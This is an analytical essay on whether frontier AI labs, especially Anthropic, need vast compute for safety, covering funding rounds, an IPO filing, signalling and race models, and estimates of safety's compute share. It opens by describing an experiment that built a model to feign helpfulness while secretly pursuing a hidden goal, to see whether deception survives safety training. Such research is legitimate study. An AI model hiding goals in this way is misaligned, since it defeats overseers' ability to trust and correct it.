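Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity*, from that July, describes an example of this research. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, was planning a version of Claude that would pretend to be merely helpful while secretly trying to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible. His team would then apply the standard training for making models behave and see whether the deception survived. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, warned him that simple deception might disappear just because it was inefficient, and Hubinger replied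 that a failure might only mean they hadn't tried hard enough to produce the deception. The experiment needs a model that can keep up a pretence, but it isn't obvious that it needs the best model in the world.

Anthropic made a different argument to investors, that it needed scale to compete. In April, TechCrunch reported on the company's slides for potential investors. Anthropic wanted to raise as much as $5 billion over two years and enter more than a dozen industries. It planned a model ten times more capable than the strongest then available, at a cost of about $1 billion over 18 months, and expected the training to take around 10²⁵ operations. It told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

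Neither the public essay nor the deck was enough on its own to understand Anthropic's plans. In the essay, the company said it was wary of speeding up AI, while in the deck it told investors that the next few years could decide who led the market permanently. The two are compatible, since a lab that wants to study frontier models has to pay for them. TechCrunch also reported only extracts from the deck, and other slides may have covered safety.

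Anthropic addressed the general public again in May, when it announced its Series C funding round. This time it put products first, then help for companies using Claude, then safety research. That was closer to the deck than to the essay, perhaps because Anthropic now had a product to sell.

### What the funding announcements promised

Anthropic's later announcements continued in that direction. The table paraphrases what Anthropic said the money was for and leaves out Series D, which became known mainly through press reports.

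| Round | Amount | Stated use of the money | What comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series A, May 2021 | $124 million | Compute-heavy research toward large AI systems that are steerable, interpretable and robust | Safety and capability together |
| Series B, April 2022 | $580 million | Large-scale infrastructure for studying and improving the safety of compute-intensive models | Safety |
| Series C, May 2023 | $450 million | Products, support for companies deploying Claude, safety research | Products |
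| Series E, March 2025 | $3.5 billion | Next-generation models, more compute, interpretability and alignment research, expansion abroad | Capability |
| Series F, September 2025 | $13 billion | Capacity for business customers, safety research, expansion abroad | Capacity |
| Series G, February 2026 | $30 billion | Frontier research, product development, infrastructure | Research in general |

In its first two funding rounds, Anthropic described the purpose of the whole sum in terms of safety. By Series E and F, safety was one item on a list, and the Series G sentence didn't mention it separately, though "frontier research" could include it. The change in wording could mean that Anthropic stopped caring about safety as it grew, but it also fits two other explanations.

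The investors changed. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded work on AI risk, led Series A. Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and also a donor to AI safety, led Series B. Later rounds depended on venture firms and government investment funds, which presumably wanted to know about customers. A company might therefore describe its aims differently even if they had not changed.

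The sums Anthropic raised also grew much faster than safety research could easily have absorbed. The first two rounds raised $704 million in total, and the last three in the table raised $46.5 billion. A safety programme costing $500 million would be 71% of the first amount and about 1% of the second. Anthropic could have expanded its safety research every year and still had less and less reason to lead a funding announcement with it.

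Either explanation weakens the case that safety accounts for the size of the later rounds. Anthropic said publicly that the money was largely for better models, more customers and the capacity to serve them. None of the announcements in the table included the amount that would go to safety.

Anthropic raised a further $65 billion in its Series H round in May 2026, at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Four days later it announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, but gave no reason for wanting to go public. The omission means little, because securities rules restrict such notices to a few basic facts.

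### The memo on Gulf money

In July 2025 Amodei wrote to Anthropic's staff about taking investment from Gulf states, in a memo that WIRED obtained. He estimated that the region had $100 billion or more available to invest, and wrote that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without access to it. He acknowledged that taking the money would probably enrich dictators and said he wasn't thrilled about that, but argued that a company could hardly operate on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success.

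He also said that Anthropic would seek purely financial investment that gave the investors no control, and that he still opposed building large AI data centres in the region, where an authoritarian government might seize or misuse them. He worried that investors could gain influence merely by suggesting they might invest more later.

Amodei's argument is based on competition, and the compute needed to compete explains the amount. He did not need to explain to his staff why being at the frontier was good for safety, because many of them had joined on that premise. The memo is persuasive evidence that he considered the money necessary to keep up with rivals, since he was admitting a downside to people likely to object to it. It is much weaker evidence that keeping up would make AI safer.

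The Qatar Investment Authority later took part in Anthropic's Series F, and Abu Dhabi's MGX co-led its Series G. In 2026 Anthropic's founders still listed authoritarian abuse among the main dangers of AI.

### Asking for less, or without safety

Safe Superintelligence tells investors to expect no ordinary products for a long time. When Sutskever and his co-founders announced the company in June 2024, they argued that a single goal would protect its safety work from short-term commercial pressure and let it "scale in peace". This argument relies more on safety than any of Anthropic's funding announcements do. The company raised $1 billion within three months to spend on computing power and staff.

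In a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, Sutskever said his company had raised $3 billion. He argued that its research budget was closer to those of larger labs than the totals suggested, because larger labs have to use much of their compute to serve customers and they divide their research among many products. If he is right, much of the money that frontier labs raise goes to serving customers and supporting products, and a lab without customers could do a comparable amount of research with far less. But his company had not released a model, so outsiders couldn't check whether its research was keeping up.

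Other large buyers have said little about safety when explaining their orders. Mark Zuckerberg said in September 2025 that it would be very unfortunate if Meta misspent a couple of hundred billion dollars, but that being late to superintelligence was the bigger risk. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, has said he sold it to Google in 2014 partly for the computing power, though the founders reportedly also asked for an ethics board as a condition of the sale.

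Meta is the nearest thing to a control group, because Zuckerberg justifies its spending mainly by citing competition. It has planned spending on the same scale as companies that also cite safety, so a lab clearly doesn't need the safety reason to want this much compute. A particular lab, such as Anthropic, might still not exist without that reason.

### Danger and safety in Anthropic's prospectus

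Anthropic wrote its S-1 for prospective shareholders, and its officers and directors had to sign it. For that reason, The State of AI, a small online publication, contrasts it with the industry's earlier talk about risk, which had very few consequences for the speakers. Anthropic is also legally liable for what the S-1 says, so its contents deserve more weight than a blog post.

All seven of Anthropic's co-founders signed its IPO letter. According to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026), they named misuse, loss of control, authoritarian abuse and economic disruption as the main risks of AI. They also advertised sales to governments, for uses ranging from child services to intelligence collection. They proposed working with free societies as a counterweight to authoritarian abuse. Alex Randall, a former adviser to Britain's Ministry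 of Defence, objected that the danger isn't confined to dictatorships, because surveillance was once limited by how many officers a state could pay to read what it collected, and AI removes that limit.

Anthropic uses the term "Company Purpose" 42 times in its IPO filing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), and tells investors it can't guarantee that it will achieve that purpose. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the company describes its approach as different from a typical company's and commits $200 million to working with governments to study AI's effects on the economy and society. Anthropic gave no dollar figure for its safety research.

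In the September draft, Anthropic presents safety and compute as complementary when it describes its strengths, but as competing for funds when it describes its risks. Its core strengths, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, include a culture in which capability and safety are "mutually reinforcing". According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, Anthropic also warns that safety work is "resource-intensive", that the returns are unclear, and that it must divide limited funds between computing power, talent and safety.

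Both descriptions can be accurate. Safety researchers may learn more from a stronger model, but if compute and safety research are paid for from the same funds, a large compute order can leave less money for safety research, including salaries, at least until the added compute brings in more revenue. The second passage therefore limits what Anthropic can claim when it says that it needs compute for safety.

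Anthropic also told investors that safety could reduce its profits. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* quotes its warning that safety measures could slow its progress compared with less constrained competitors. Such a delay would matter because models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter. The company said it had lost revenue by refusing to let customers use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. After it took that position publicly in February 2026, President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

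Companies have a legal reason to admit as much as possible in a risk section, so the usual rule that statements making a company look less profitable are more believable than boasts may not apply there. John Coffee, a securities-law expert at Columbia Law School, says in Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* that once the regulator has signed off on such disclosures, they limit Anthropic's liability for securities fraud if disaster strikes. A company that cared only about money would therefore have good reason to include the same warnings.

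### Do the warnings sell shares?

Many commentators saw the warnings as part of the sales pitch, since saying that a product might end the world implies that it is very powerful and makes the company look like the responsible one to buy it from. The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril* reports that Anthropic offered "potentially decisive influence over a broad range of human undertakings" in the draft, alongside its warnings of catastrophe. Margaret O'Mara, a historian of the technology economy, observed that companies going public in the dotcom boom could promise big, safe growth, whereas AI companies call their technology both world-changing and dangerous.

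Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports Amodei's claim that Anthropic has succeeded because it tries to build safe AI, and businesses want models they can understand and control. This commercial case for safety is plausible for everyday reliability, but less so for research on dangers that customers won't encounter for years. Anthropic usually cites those dangers when it explains why it exists.

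Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, concluded almost the opposite. He thinks Anthropic wanted to claim a big mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. He notes that it mentions existential risk (human extinction or something as bad) only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats making AI share human aims as a mostly routine problem. In his view, it played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

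The length of the risk section in Anthropic's IPO filing is weak evidence of how seriously the company treated extinction. The section fills 93 of 335 pages, or 28%, compared with about 14% in SpaceX's filing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. But those pages also cover hackers, lawsuits, copyright and possible AI taxes. Jay Ritter, a professor at the University of Florida who studies public offerings, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks.

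The business plan is better evidence for Mowshowitz. He says its core is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. In the risk section, Anthropic warns that the same process could pass hidden flaws from one model to the next and produce new models too quickly for the company to evaluate. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety.

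The two readings are compatible because warning about a danger is different from accepting the cost of dealing with it. Anthropic could tell investors that AI is dangerous without giving up any revenue, and the warning might even make its models seem more valuable. Telling them that it would hold back a profitable model for a year is much less attractive. The filing contains many general warnings about danger, but its examples of giving up revenue for safety mostly concern limits that were already in place. This suggests that Anthropic expected investors to welcome its concern about safety as long as the cost stayed moderate.

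### Who has to slow down first

Anthropic's statements to each audience about slowing down are the clearest test of what it would give up. It submitted its draft S-1 in the same week in June 2026 that it called for the world to have an option to pause AI development. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* examines this timing. On 12 September Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow the pace. He offered outside evaluators the same access to Anthropic's models that its employees have, and he asked for regulation and for labs to cooperate until it came.

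By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic says in the S-1 that it will take in the evaluators on its own, but that the rest of the plan must apply across the industry. Kaplan had used similar reasoning earlier in the year, when he told TIME that it no longer made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The condition follows from the argument that careful labs need to lead. Investors would also prefer it, because it means that Anthropic won't give up its position while its competitors keep theirs.

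On the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman gave safety as a reason for OpenAI not to list in 2026, telling Fortune that "given everything happening with safety" it would be an ill-advised moment to go public. But the company had already indicated that it probably wouldn't be ready until the following year, and Yeni Şafak reports that it also wanted to see how the market received Anthropic. Safety may have been one of Altman's reasons, but it apparently had very little effect on the date.

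Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and Amodei marked the occasion with a message that went further than the prospectus. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote, as quoted by Hindustan Times. He promised that Anthropic would pace training and deployment for as long as it took to be confident that its systems were safe and would remain under human control. He said that the hardest safety work was still ahead and that staff would have to spend more of their effort checking the company's models. He argued that the money from the offering strengthened the company's resolve.

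The message and the S-1 would be consistent if Anthropic meant to delay any model it considers unsafe, whatever its competitors do, but to slow its overall progress only if they do too. But Amodei named no test that a model must pass and nobody outside the company who would decide, so Anthropic could keep the promise just by being confident that its models are safe. His claim about the money is also open to doubt. Cash does make it easier to survive a delay, but the company raised it largely to meet contracts that require its sales to keep growing.

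Anthropic shared Amodei's message after trading had opened. By then, investors in the offering had committed their money on the basis of a prospectus that described slowing frontier AI development as dependent on everyone else.

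## What economic models say about the incentive to cite safety

A lab can tell investors that it needs compute for safety without setting any aside for that purpose. Economists analyse claims like this with signalling models, in which one side knows something about itself that the other can't observe. In Michael Spence's original example, a job applicant pays for a degree to convince employers that she is able. Signalling models can show when a claim about safety is credible, though they can't reveal a particular lab's motive. Models of technology races can show what might happen if investors reward the lab that makes the claim.

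### When funders should believe a safety claim

Suppose a careful lab wants compute for safety research, while a growth lab wants only scale. Funders prefer careful labs but can't tell the two apart. Convincing funders that it is careful is worth 10 to either lab, perhaps because it brings in more money on better terms.

If a lab gives up nothing by claiming to be careful, careful and careless labs will both make the claim. A funder who thought a lab had a 50% chance of being careful will still think so after hearing it.

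Now suppose funders believe the claim only if a lab backs it by restricting how it uses its compute, for example by reserving a fifth of its chips for safety research. The careful lab meant to use most of those chips for safety anyway, so it would lose only 3. The growth lab wanted to train larger models with them, so it would lose 15.

| What a lab must do to be believed | Careful lab's net gain | Growth lab's net gain | Who makes the claim |
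|---|---|---|---|
| Make a statement | 10 | 10 | Both |
| Restrict its compute | 10 − 3 = 7 | 10 − 15 = −5 | Only the careful lab |
| Restrict its compute, but with room to relabel | 10 − 3 = 7 | 10 − 6 = 4 | Both |

In the last row, the growth lab counts work it wanted to do anyway, such as training models to follow instructions, as safety research. This lowers its cost of complying to 6, so it can profit by copying the careful lab, and funders can no longer tell the two labs apart.

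*On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (2026) gives the general condition for a signal to work in this kind of game: the gain must lie between the two labs' costs. A signal can therefore fail because the gain has grown. If convincing funders becomes worth 20, the growth lab will accept a cost of 15. A restriction that was persuasive when a lab was raising $500 million may be weak evidence when it is raising $50 billion, unless the cost of the restriction has grown too.

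Even when the condition holds, there is another stable outcome in which neither lab restricts its compute. If funders ignore restrictions, the careful lab would lose 3 by restricting and gain nothing. The absence of a costly signal is therefore weak evidence that a lab is insincere, since the lab may expect no reward for sending one.

A restriction that the growth lab can afford may still carry some information. Suppose half of all labs are careful, and a lab's gain is 10 times the probability that funders think it is careful. If every growth lab copied the careful labs' restriction at a cost of 6, funders' estimate would stay at 50%, and the gain would be only 5, less than the cost. If two-thirds of them copied it, 60% of the labs with the restriction would be careful, and the gain would be 6, equal to the cost. Funders could then raise their estimate from 50% to 60%, which is a weak basis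 for a $50 billion investment.

### Four kinds of costly signal

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes four ways governments and companies can make their stated intentions costly. The table gives CSET's examples, and the last column applies the relabelling problem to each.

| Kind of signal | When the lab pays | Example | How a growth lab could send it cheaply |
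|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models | Word the promise so vaguely that nobody can show a breach |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever it does later | A large investment in testing facilities | Use the facilities to improve its products |
| Installment costs | Over time | Accounting tools that track the use of AI chips in data centres | Log capability research as safety research |
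| Reducible costs | At the start, but it can earn the money back | Investment in models whose workings people can inspect | Earn the money back from customers who want such models |

The total cost of a signal matters less than how much that cost differs between the two labs. A $1 billion testing facility costs both labs the same, so it distinguishes them only if the careful lab has more use for it. Chip accounting comes closest to the example with costs of 3 and 15, because the growth lab loses out again each time it wants the reserved chips for something else. But that depends on somebody checking the labels. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* also warns that transparency can conflict with privacy and security, and a detailed log of a lab's chips would presumably interest its competitors.

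*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses the same four categories to analyze how the United States could reassure its rivals that it wouldn't use powerful AI to destroy them. The paper is about states, but it raises two further problems that also apply to labs.

The first is that the sender's power can grow. A promise holds only if the sender would lose more than it would gain by breaking it, and AI might make that gain enormous. If breaking a promise would lead to a week of bad press, a lab might keep it when breaking it would bring in $1 billion of sales, but not when it would bring in $100 billion.

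The sender's aims can also change, which Patell and Guest call a "type shift". A lab's founders can leave, its board can change, and its new shareholders may care about different things, but the standard models assume that a careful sender stays careful. A restriction that cost the lab 3 when it made the promise could cost it 12 five years later, and even a sincere signal at the start gave funders no information about that change. Continuing costs are better in this respect because funders can see whether the lab still bears them.

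### What happens when labs race

If investors believe a lab's safety claim and reward it with cheaper capital, the effect on AI safety depends partly on how rival labs respond.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this problem, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works. If it fails, the resulting disaster is equally bad for everyone.

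The teams also have some degree of "enmity", meaning how much they mind a rival's success. At 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In one case, two teams have an enmity of 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. Capability ranges from 0 to 1, so the weakest possible team could tie with the strongest by skipping all precautions if the strongest took all of them.

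If one team lowers its safety by a percentage point, its chance of winning rises by a point. What it gains by winning instead of its rival is the probability that the AI works. The cost is an extra point of disaster risk in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is half of them. The gain and cost balance when safety is 0.5, so the probability of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each would have won anyway only a fifth of the time, so skimping costs less, and the probability of disaster rises to 80%. The general formula, up to a maximum of 1, is:

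*safety = range of capability ÷ (enmity × number of teams)*

Halving the enmity between two teams makes full safety an equilibrium, and the risk falls to zero. Giving the teams more information raises the risk. If two fully hostile teams know each other's capabilities, the probability of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because the leader cuts its safety whenever its rival is close behind. This is a problem for anyone who wants labs to publish how they use their compute, because the disclosure that makes a safety claim believable could also show rivals how close the race is.

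The model doesn't include the price of compute, so the effect of cheaper chips has to be inferred from its other terms. If cheaper chips let more teams enter, the race usually becomes more dangerous, but if they make capability matter more relative to the advantage from skipping precautions, it becomes safer. The model doesn't determine which effect is larger.

Enmity also only partly fits the argument that careful labs need to lead. A lab making that argument mainly fears that its rival will fail, whereas enmity measures how much the lab would mind the rival succeeding. But a lab can easily move from the first fear to the second. If its leaders come to think any victory by a rival would be terrible, they have a stronger reason to cut their own precautions, and may sincerely describe that as a decision made for safety.

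### Cheaper compute and the safety tax

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) includes the price of compute in its model of a race between AI labs. Each lab buys compute and divides it between safety and performance. Its chance of winning equals its share of the labs' total performance, and its safety determines the chance that it avoids causing a disaster. The labs want to win and to avoid disasters.

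The central idea is the safety tax, the extra cost of deploying a safe system rather than an equally capable unsafe one. In the model, a lab's safety is:

*s = A × (safety compute)^α ÷ p^θ, where p = B × (performance compute)^β*

Here *s* is the odds of avoiding disaster and *p* is performance. *A* and *B* measure how productive the lab is, and α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with compute. θ measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe, so a high θ means a high safety tax.

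Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a lab has odds of 9 to 1 against disaster, or a 10% risk. The lab then quadruples its compute for both safety and performance. If θ is 0.5, the odds improve to about 12.7 to 1, and the risk falls to 7%. If θ is 1.5, the odds worsen to about 6.4 to 1, and the risk rises to 14%, even though the lab still devotes the same share of its compute to safety.

Jensen and colleagues found the same threshold when they modeled competition between identical labs. Cheaper compute reduces safety if θ is greater than α/β and increases it if θ is smaller. A lab that claims more compute will make AI safer is therefore assuming that θ is smaller than α/β for frontier models, but the paper doesn't measure these quantities.

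The modelled effect of subsidising a single lab depends on the size of the subsidy. A large enough subsidy makes a disaster very unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured lab can stop worrying about performance. But a small subsidy can make a disaster more likely. Investors who give a careful lab better terms are in effect subsidising it.

Jensen and colleagues found that a subsidy should go to the more careful of two labs when that lab thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rival does, and only the winner can cause a disaster. If it thinks safety is only somewhat harder, the subsidy often makes things worse. When they instead defined the careful lab as the one that thinks a disaster would be worse, they found that under many assumptions it was better to subsidise the less careful lab. The less careful lab responds to a well-funded competitor by taking less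 care over safety, and the careful lab may not be able to make up for that with its own safety spending.

These results come from solving the model by computer for many sets of numbers, not from mathematical proofs. The model assumes that labs can't enter or leave the race and that the size of the prize is fixed. It also assumes that every lab values safety only because a disaster would harm it. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that a lab that cared purely about safety would behave differently, so the model applies best to labs whose motives are mostly competitive. Still, the results are a good reason to doubt that funding the somewhat more careful lab must make AI safer, even if that lab's safety claim is true.

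### Where extra safety compute could come from

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) examines whether a lab that must give more compute to safety research should take it from customers or from capability research. It is a working paper by a single economist, who used Anthropic's Claude to help with the algebra and code, and its numbers are calculated from assumed inputs.

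The hypothetical lab starts with 50% of its compute on capability research, 5% on safety research and 45% on serving customers. At full speed, the lab takes 18 months to go from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top experts. A regulator divides the compute to minimise the probability that humans permanently lose control of AI. The regulator can take only a limited amount of service from customers, about two months' worth in the main case, and cannot delay any advance in capability by more than a year.

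Taking compute from customers reduces their service immediately but doesn't delay the lab's progress. Taking it from capability research slows that progress, which gives safety researchers more time before each new level of danger but also keeps the lab at each level for longer. Customers are still worse off, because they get better models later. They may also have to wait until the 18-month period ends to get the chips freed from capability research.

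Which source of compute removes more danger per unit of lost service depends on how many of those chips customers could eventually use. In the main case, it is capability research if customers would end up with less than 63.5% of the lab's compute, and customers if they would end up with more. If customers can use all the released chips, their share rises to 95%. Each month of delay then loses a lot of service, and taking compute from customers removes more danger (0.084 units of accumulated hazard per unit of lost service, against 0.062 from research). If customers can't use any of the released chips, their share stays at 45%. Each month of delay then loses little service, and taking compute from research removes more danger, at 0.111 units per unit of lost service.

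The threshold is very sensitive to the inputs. If customers may lose three times as much service, it rises above 100%, so the lab gives up less by taking compute from research, however much customers can use. The threshold also exceeds 100% in the main case if capability research starts with more than 64% of the compute. Gan notes that at least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 did not go to serving paying customers, and concludes that the company's extra safety compute should come from capability research. This is plausible, but the margin may be thin, because the 73% includes free access to Claude and Anthropic's own use of it.

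In the model, the regulator can reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is lower, using only compute diverted from customers. Safety research gets more than a third of the lab's compute at first, and its share falls back to 5% by the time the lab is halfway to the final level of capability. Early safety work is more valuable because it reduces all the danger that comes later. Spreading the same sacrifice evenly, with about 15% of compute for safety throughout, reduces the probability only from 75% to 58%.

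Gan's two headline reductions in the probability of catastrophe, from 75% to 51% and from 25% to 14%, reflect the same proportional cut in danger. Gan adds up the danger over the whole period as cumulative hazard, *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). The safety programme removes about 49% of the hazard in both cases, lowering *H* from 1.39 to 0.71 in the first and from 0.29 to 0.15 in the second.

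That 49% depends on the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has also proposed minimum compute shares for safety research. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the 75% to 40%, again using the group's judgment. If safety research is only a quarter as productive and the underlying dangers are unchanged, the probability at full speed is 97.9%, and giving safety 14.5% of the compute throughout reduces it only to 96.8%. The paper therefore shows what follows from a set of beliefs, but a lab can't use it to determine how much safety compute is enough.

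The model also can't support a claim that a lab must buy more chips for safety. The lab's stock of compute grows at a fixed rate whatever the regulator does, so all of the reduction comes from dividing the same chips differently. In the main case, safety progress depends on the share of compute that safety research gets, not the amount, so extra chips wouldn't speed it up. Gan also tries a version in which the part of safety progress that needs compute grows with the square root of the lab's total stock, which lowers the probability of catastrophe at full speed from 75% to 59%. Whether more chips help safety therefore depends largely on what Gan assumes, and the lab in the model has no motives of its own that could explain why it wanted them.

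Another difficulty is that some safety work also advances capability. Gan considers a case in which each unit of safety compute speeds up development as much as a fifth of a unit of capability research would. Customers then get better models sooner, so the regulator could move more compute to safety without exceeding the limit on lost service. A regulator who must set a fixed rule without knowing about this effect can end up with a probability of catastrophe 5.9 percentage points higher than an informed regulator would. Uncertainty about the productivity of safety research matters much less for choosing the best rule, though it greatly affects the danger that remains.

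The same overlap makes safety claims harder to believe. If work that a lab can honestly call safety research also makes its models more capable, a growth lab gives up less by reserving chips for it, so its loss from copying the careful lab could fall from 15 towards 6.

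## How much computing safety work uses

The compute shares in Gan's model are assumptions. Anthropic published a measured share on 17 September 2026, five days after Amodei's essay on slowing the pace, and it seems to be the only one a frontier lab has published. It covers one week at one company, but it gives a first rough answer to the attribution question.

### Anthropic's sample week

About 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026 went to safety work. According to Infobae, this included alignment (getting models to pursue the aims people intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and evaluation tests. Anthropic separately measured research carried out by AI agents and found a safety share of about 12%.

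The company calls both figures conservative, partly because it counts work as capability work when it helps safety and capability equally. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site, adds that Anthropic left out the compute for safety classifiers, the filters that screen requests and answers. The rule for shared work could matter a lot. If a lab uses 6% of its research compute purely for safety and another 10% for work that serves both aims equally, Anthropic's rule gives 6%, while splitting the shared work evenly gives 11%. Knowing the size of the shared category would be at least as useful as knowing the 6%.

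News reports disagree about what the 12% means. In the Bloomberg report *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary wrote that 6 to 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research. This presents two separate measurements as the ends of one range. It also overstates monitoring's share of Anthropic's computing resources, because the percentages leave out the chips that serve customers and count much more safety work than monitoring.

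Soni, Infobae, IT之家 and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* all report 12% as the safety share within AI-driven research, which is very probably right. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* instead reports that AI-driven research used 12% of all research compute.

If they are, the two percentages also limit how much of the research compute the agents can have used. If the agents had used half, their safety projects alone would have made up the full 6%, leaving none for safety research led by people. Their share was therefore presumably below half. If it was a quarter, safety got 4% of the remaining compute, compared with 12% of the agents' compute. One likely reason for such a gap is that the remainder includes large training runs, which use many chips and count as capability work.

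A single week may also be unrepresentative. The safety share could be much higher in a week of testing before a release than in a week when one big training run occupies most of the chips. Anthropic has given no figure for an earlier period, so outsiders can't tell whether the share is rising or falling, although the company plans to publish the measurements regularly. It describes them as prototypes and expects the numbers to change if labs agree to slow down. Anthropic also did the classifying itself, though it plans to let outside evaluators monitor the figures. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

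No comparable figure from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI seems to be public. The day before Anthropic's release, OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected or unauthorized behavior by its models and said it would report such behavior regularly, but those reports don't show how it divides its compute. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured to safety work, but that doesn't show how much it used. Larsen and Dean's sketch of a lab's public breakdown implies that about 6% of research compute goes to work that doesn't advance capability. Their lab is hypothetical, and they published two months after Anthropic, so the match with Anthropic's figure doesn't confirm it.

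### From a percentage to dollars

Anthropic's compute for training, research and internal use cost an estimated $5.93 billion in the first half of 2026. Six percent of that is about $0.36 billion, or 4% of the $8.95 billion the company spent on all compute and infrastructure.

This result depends on three assumptions: that the July week was typical, that the $5.93 billion covers the same activities as Anthropic's own measure of research compute, and that the $5.93 billion is right. That figure is an outside estimate, calculated by subtraction. The table changes one assumption at a time.

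| Assumption | Safety compute, first half of 2026 | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|
| All three hold | $0.36 billion | 4.0% |
| Free access to Claude cost nothing, so research cost $6.57 billion | $0.39 billion | 4.4% |
| A quarter of the $5.93 billion went to ordinary company work | $0.27 billion | 3.0% |
| The usual safety share was half that of the sample week | $0.18 billion | 2.0% |
| The usual safety share was double that of the sample week | $0.71 billion | 8.0% |

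The estimate is therefore most sensitive to whether the week was typical, and less sensitive to uncertainty about the accounts. Anthropic can settle whether the week was typical by publishing data for more weeks.

The dates don't quite match either, because the sample week fell in the third quarter, when Anthropic's quarterly compute bill rose to about $10 billion. If two-thirds of that also went to research and the safety share stayed at 6%, safety work used about $0.4 billion of compute that quarter, more than in the whole previous half-year.

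Direct use by safety researchers accounts for very little of the compute Anthropic bought. Without it, the half-year bill would have been about $8.6 billion instead of $8.95 billion. Even if the safety share were twice as large, 92% of the compute would still go to other purposes. Safety could explain much more of the bill only indirectly, for example if a lab needs to train a frontier model to study it.

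### What filters and interpretability tools cost

The 6% excludes filters that run while a model serves customers, and the compute these filters need has fallen quickly. In early 2025 Anthropic reported on its Constitutional Classifiers, which recognise attempts to extract dangerous information. It trained them on artificial examples generated from a written list of rules. They added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model and made it refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic. In January 2026 the company described a successor that added only about 1% and refused about 0.05%.

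Most of the saving came from running the more compute-intensive classifier only on conversations that look suspicious. A check that uses less compute, and partly reuses calculations the model already made while producing its answer, screens all the traffic first.

If filters like these had covered all of the paid use behind Anthropic's $2.38 billion serving bill, filtering would have accounted for about $460 million of it at the older overhead and about $24 million at the newer one. The first figure is more than the estimate for all safety research. Someone who compared only the spending would conclude that the company had cut filtering by 95%, when it had found a cheaper way to do it. This is a serious problem for any rule that judges a lab by its safety share alone.

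Interpretability tools have to be trained before anyone can use them. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, released in 2024, is a set of more than 400 sparse autoencoders, small networks that break down a model's internal activity into pieces that people may be able to understand. The company trained them on its Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns). It said training the autoencoders took about 15% of the compute it had used to train the 9-billion-parameter model.

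A dollar estimate is possible from that model's size and training data. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) that the model reads, and Gemma 2 9B read 8 trillion tokens:

*6 × (9 × 10⁹) × (8 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.3 × 10²³ operations*

Fifteen percent of this is about 6.5 × 10²² operations. An H100 running at 40% of its peak would need about 45,000 hours, which costs roughly $110,000 at $2.50 an hour. Google used its own chips, and the estimate leaves out failed attempts and the storage of some 20 million gigabytes of data, so the full cost was higher, though still tiny for a frontier lab.

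Gemma 2 was never a frontier model. For the hypothetical training run of 10²⁶ operations that costs $174 million, 15% would be $26 million, or about 7% of Anthropic's estimated safety compute for half a year. A lab that wanted new tools for every model it trained would have to pay for them each time. The 15% also may not hold at that size, because a larger model may need many more autoencoders to describe it equally well.

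### Safety research by AI agents

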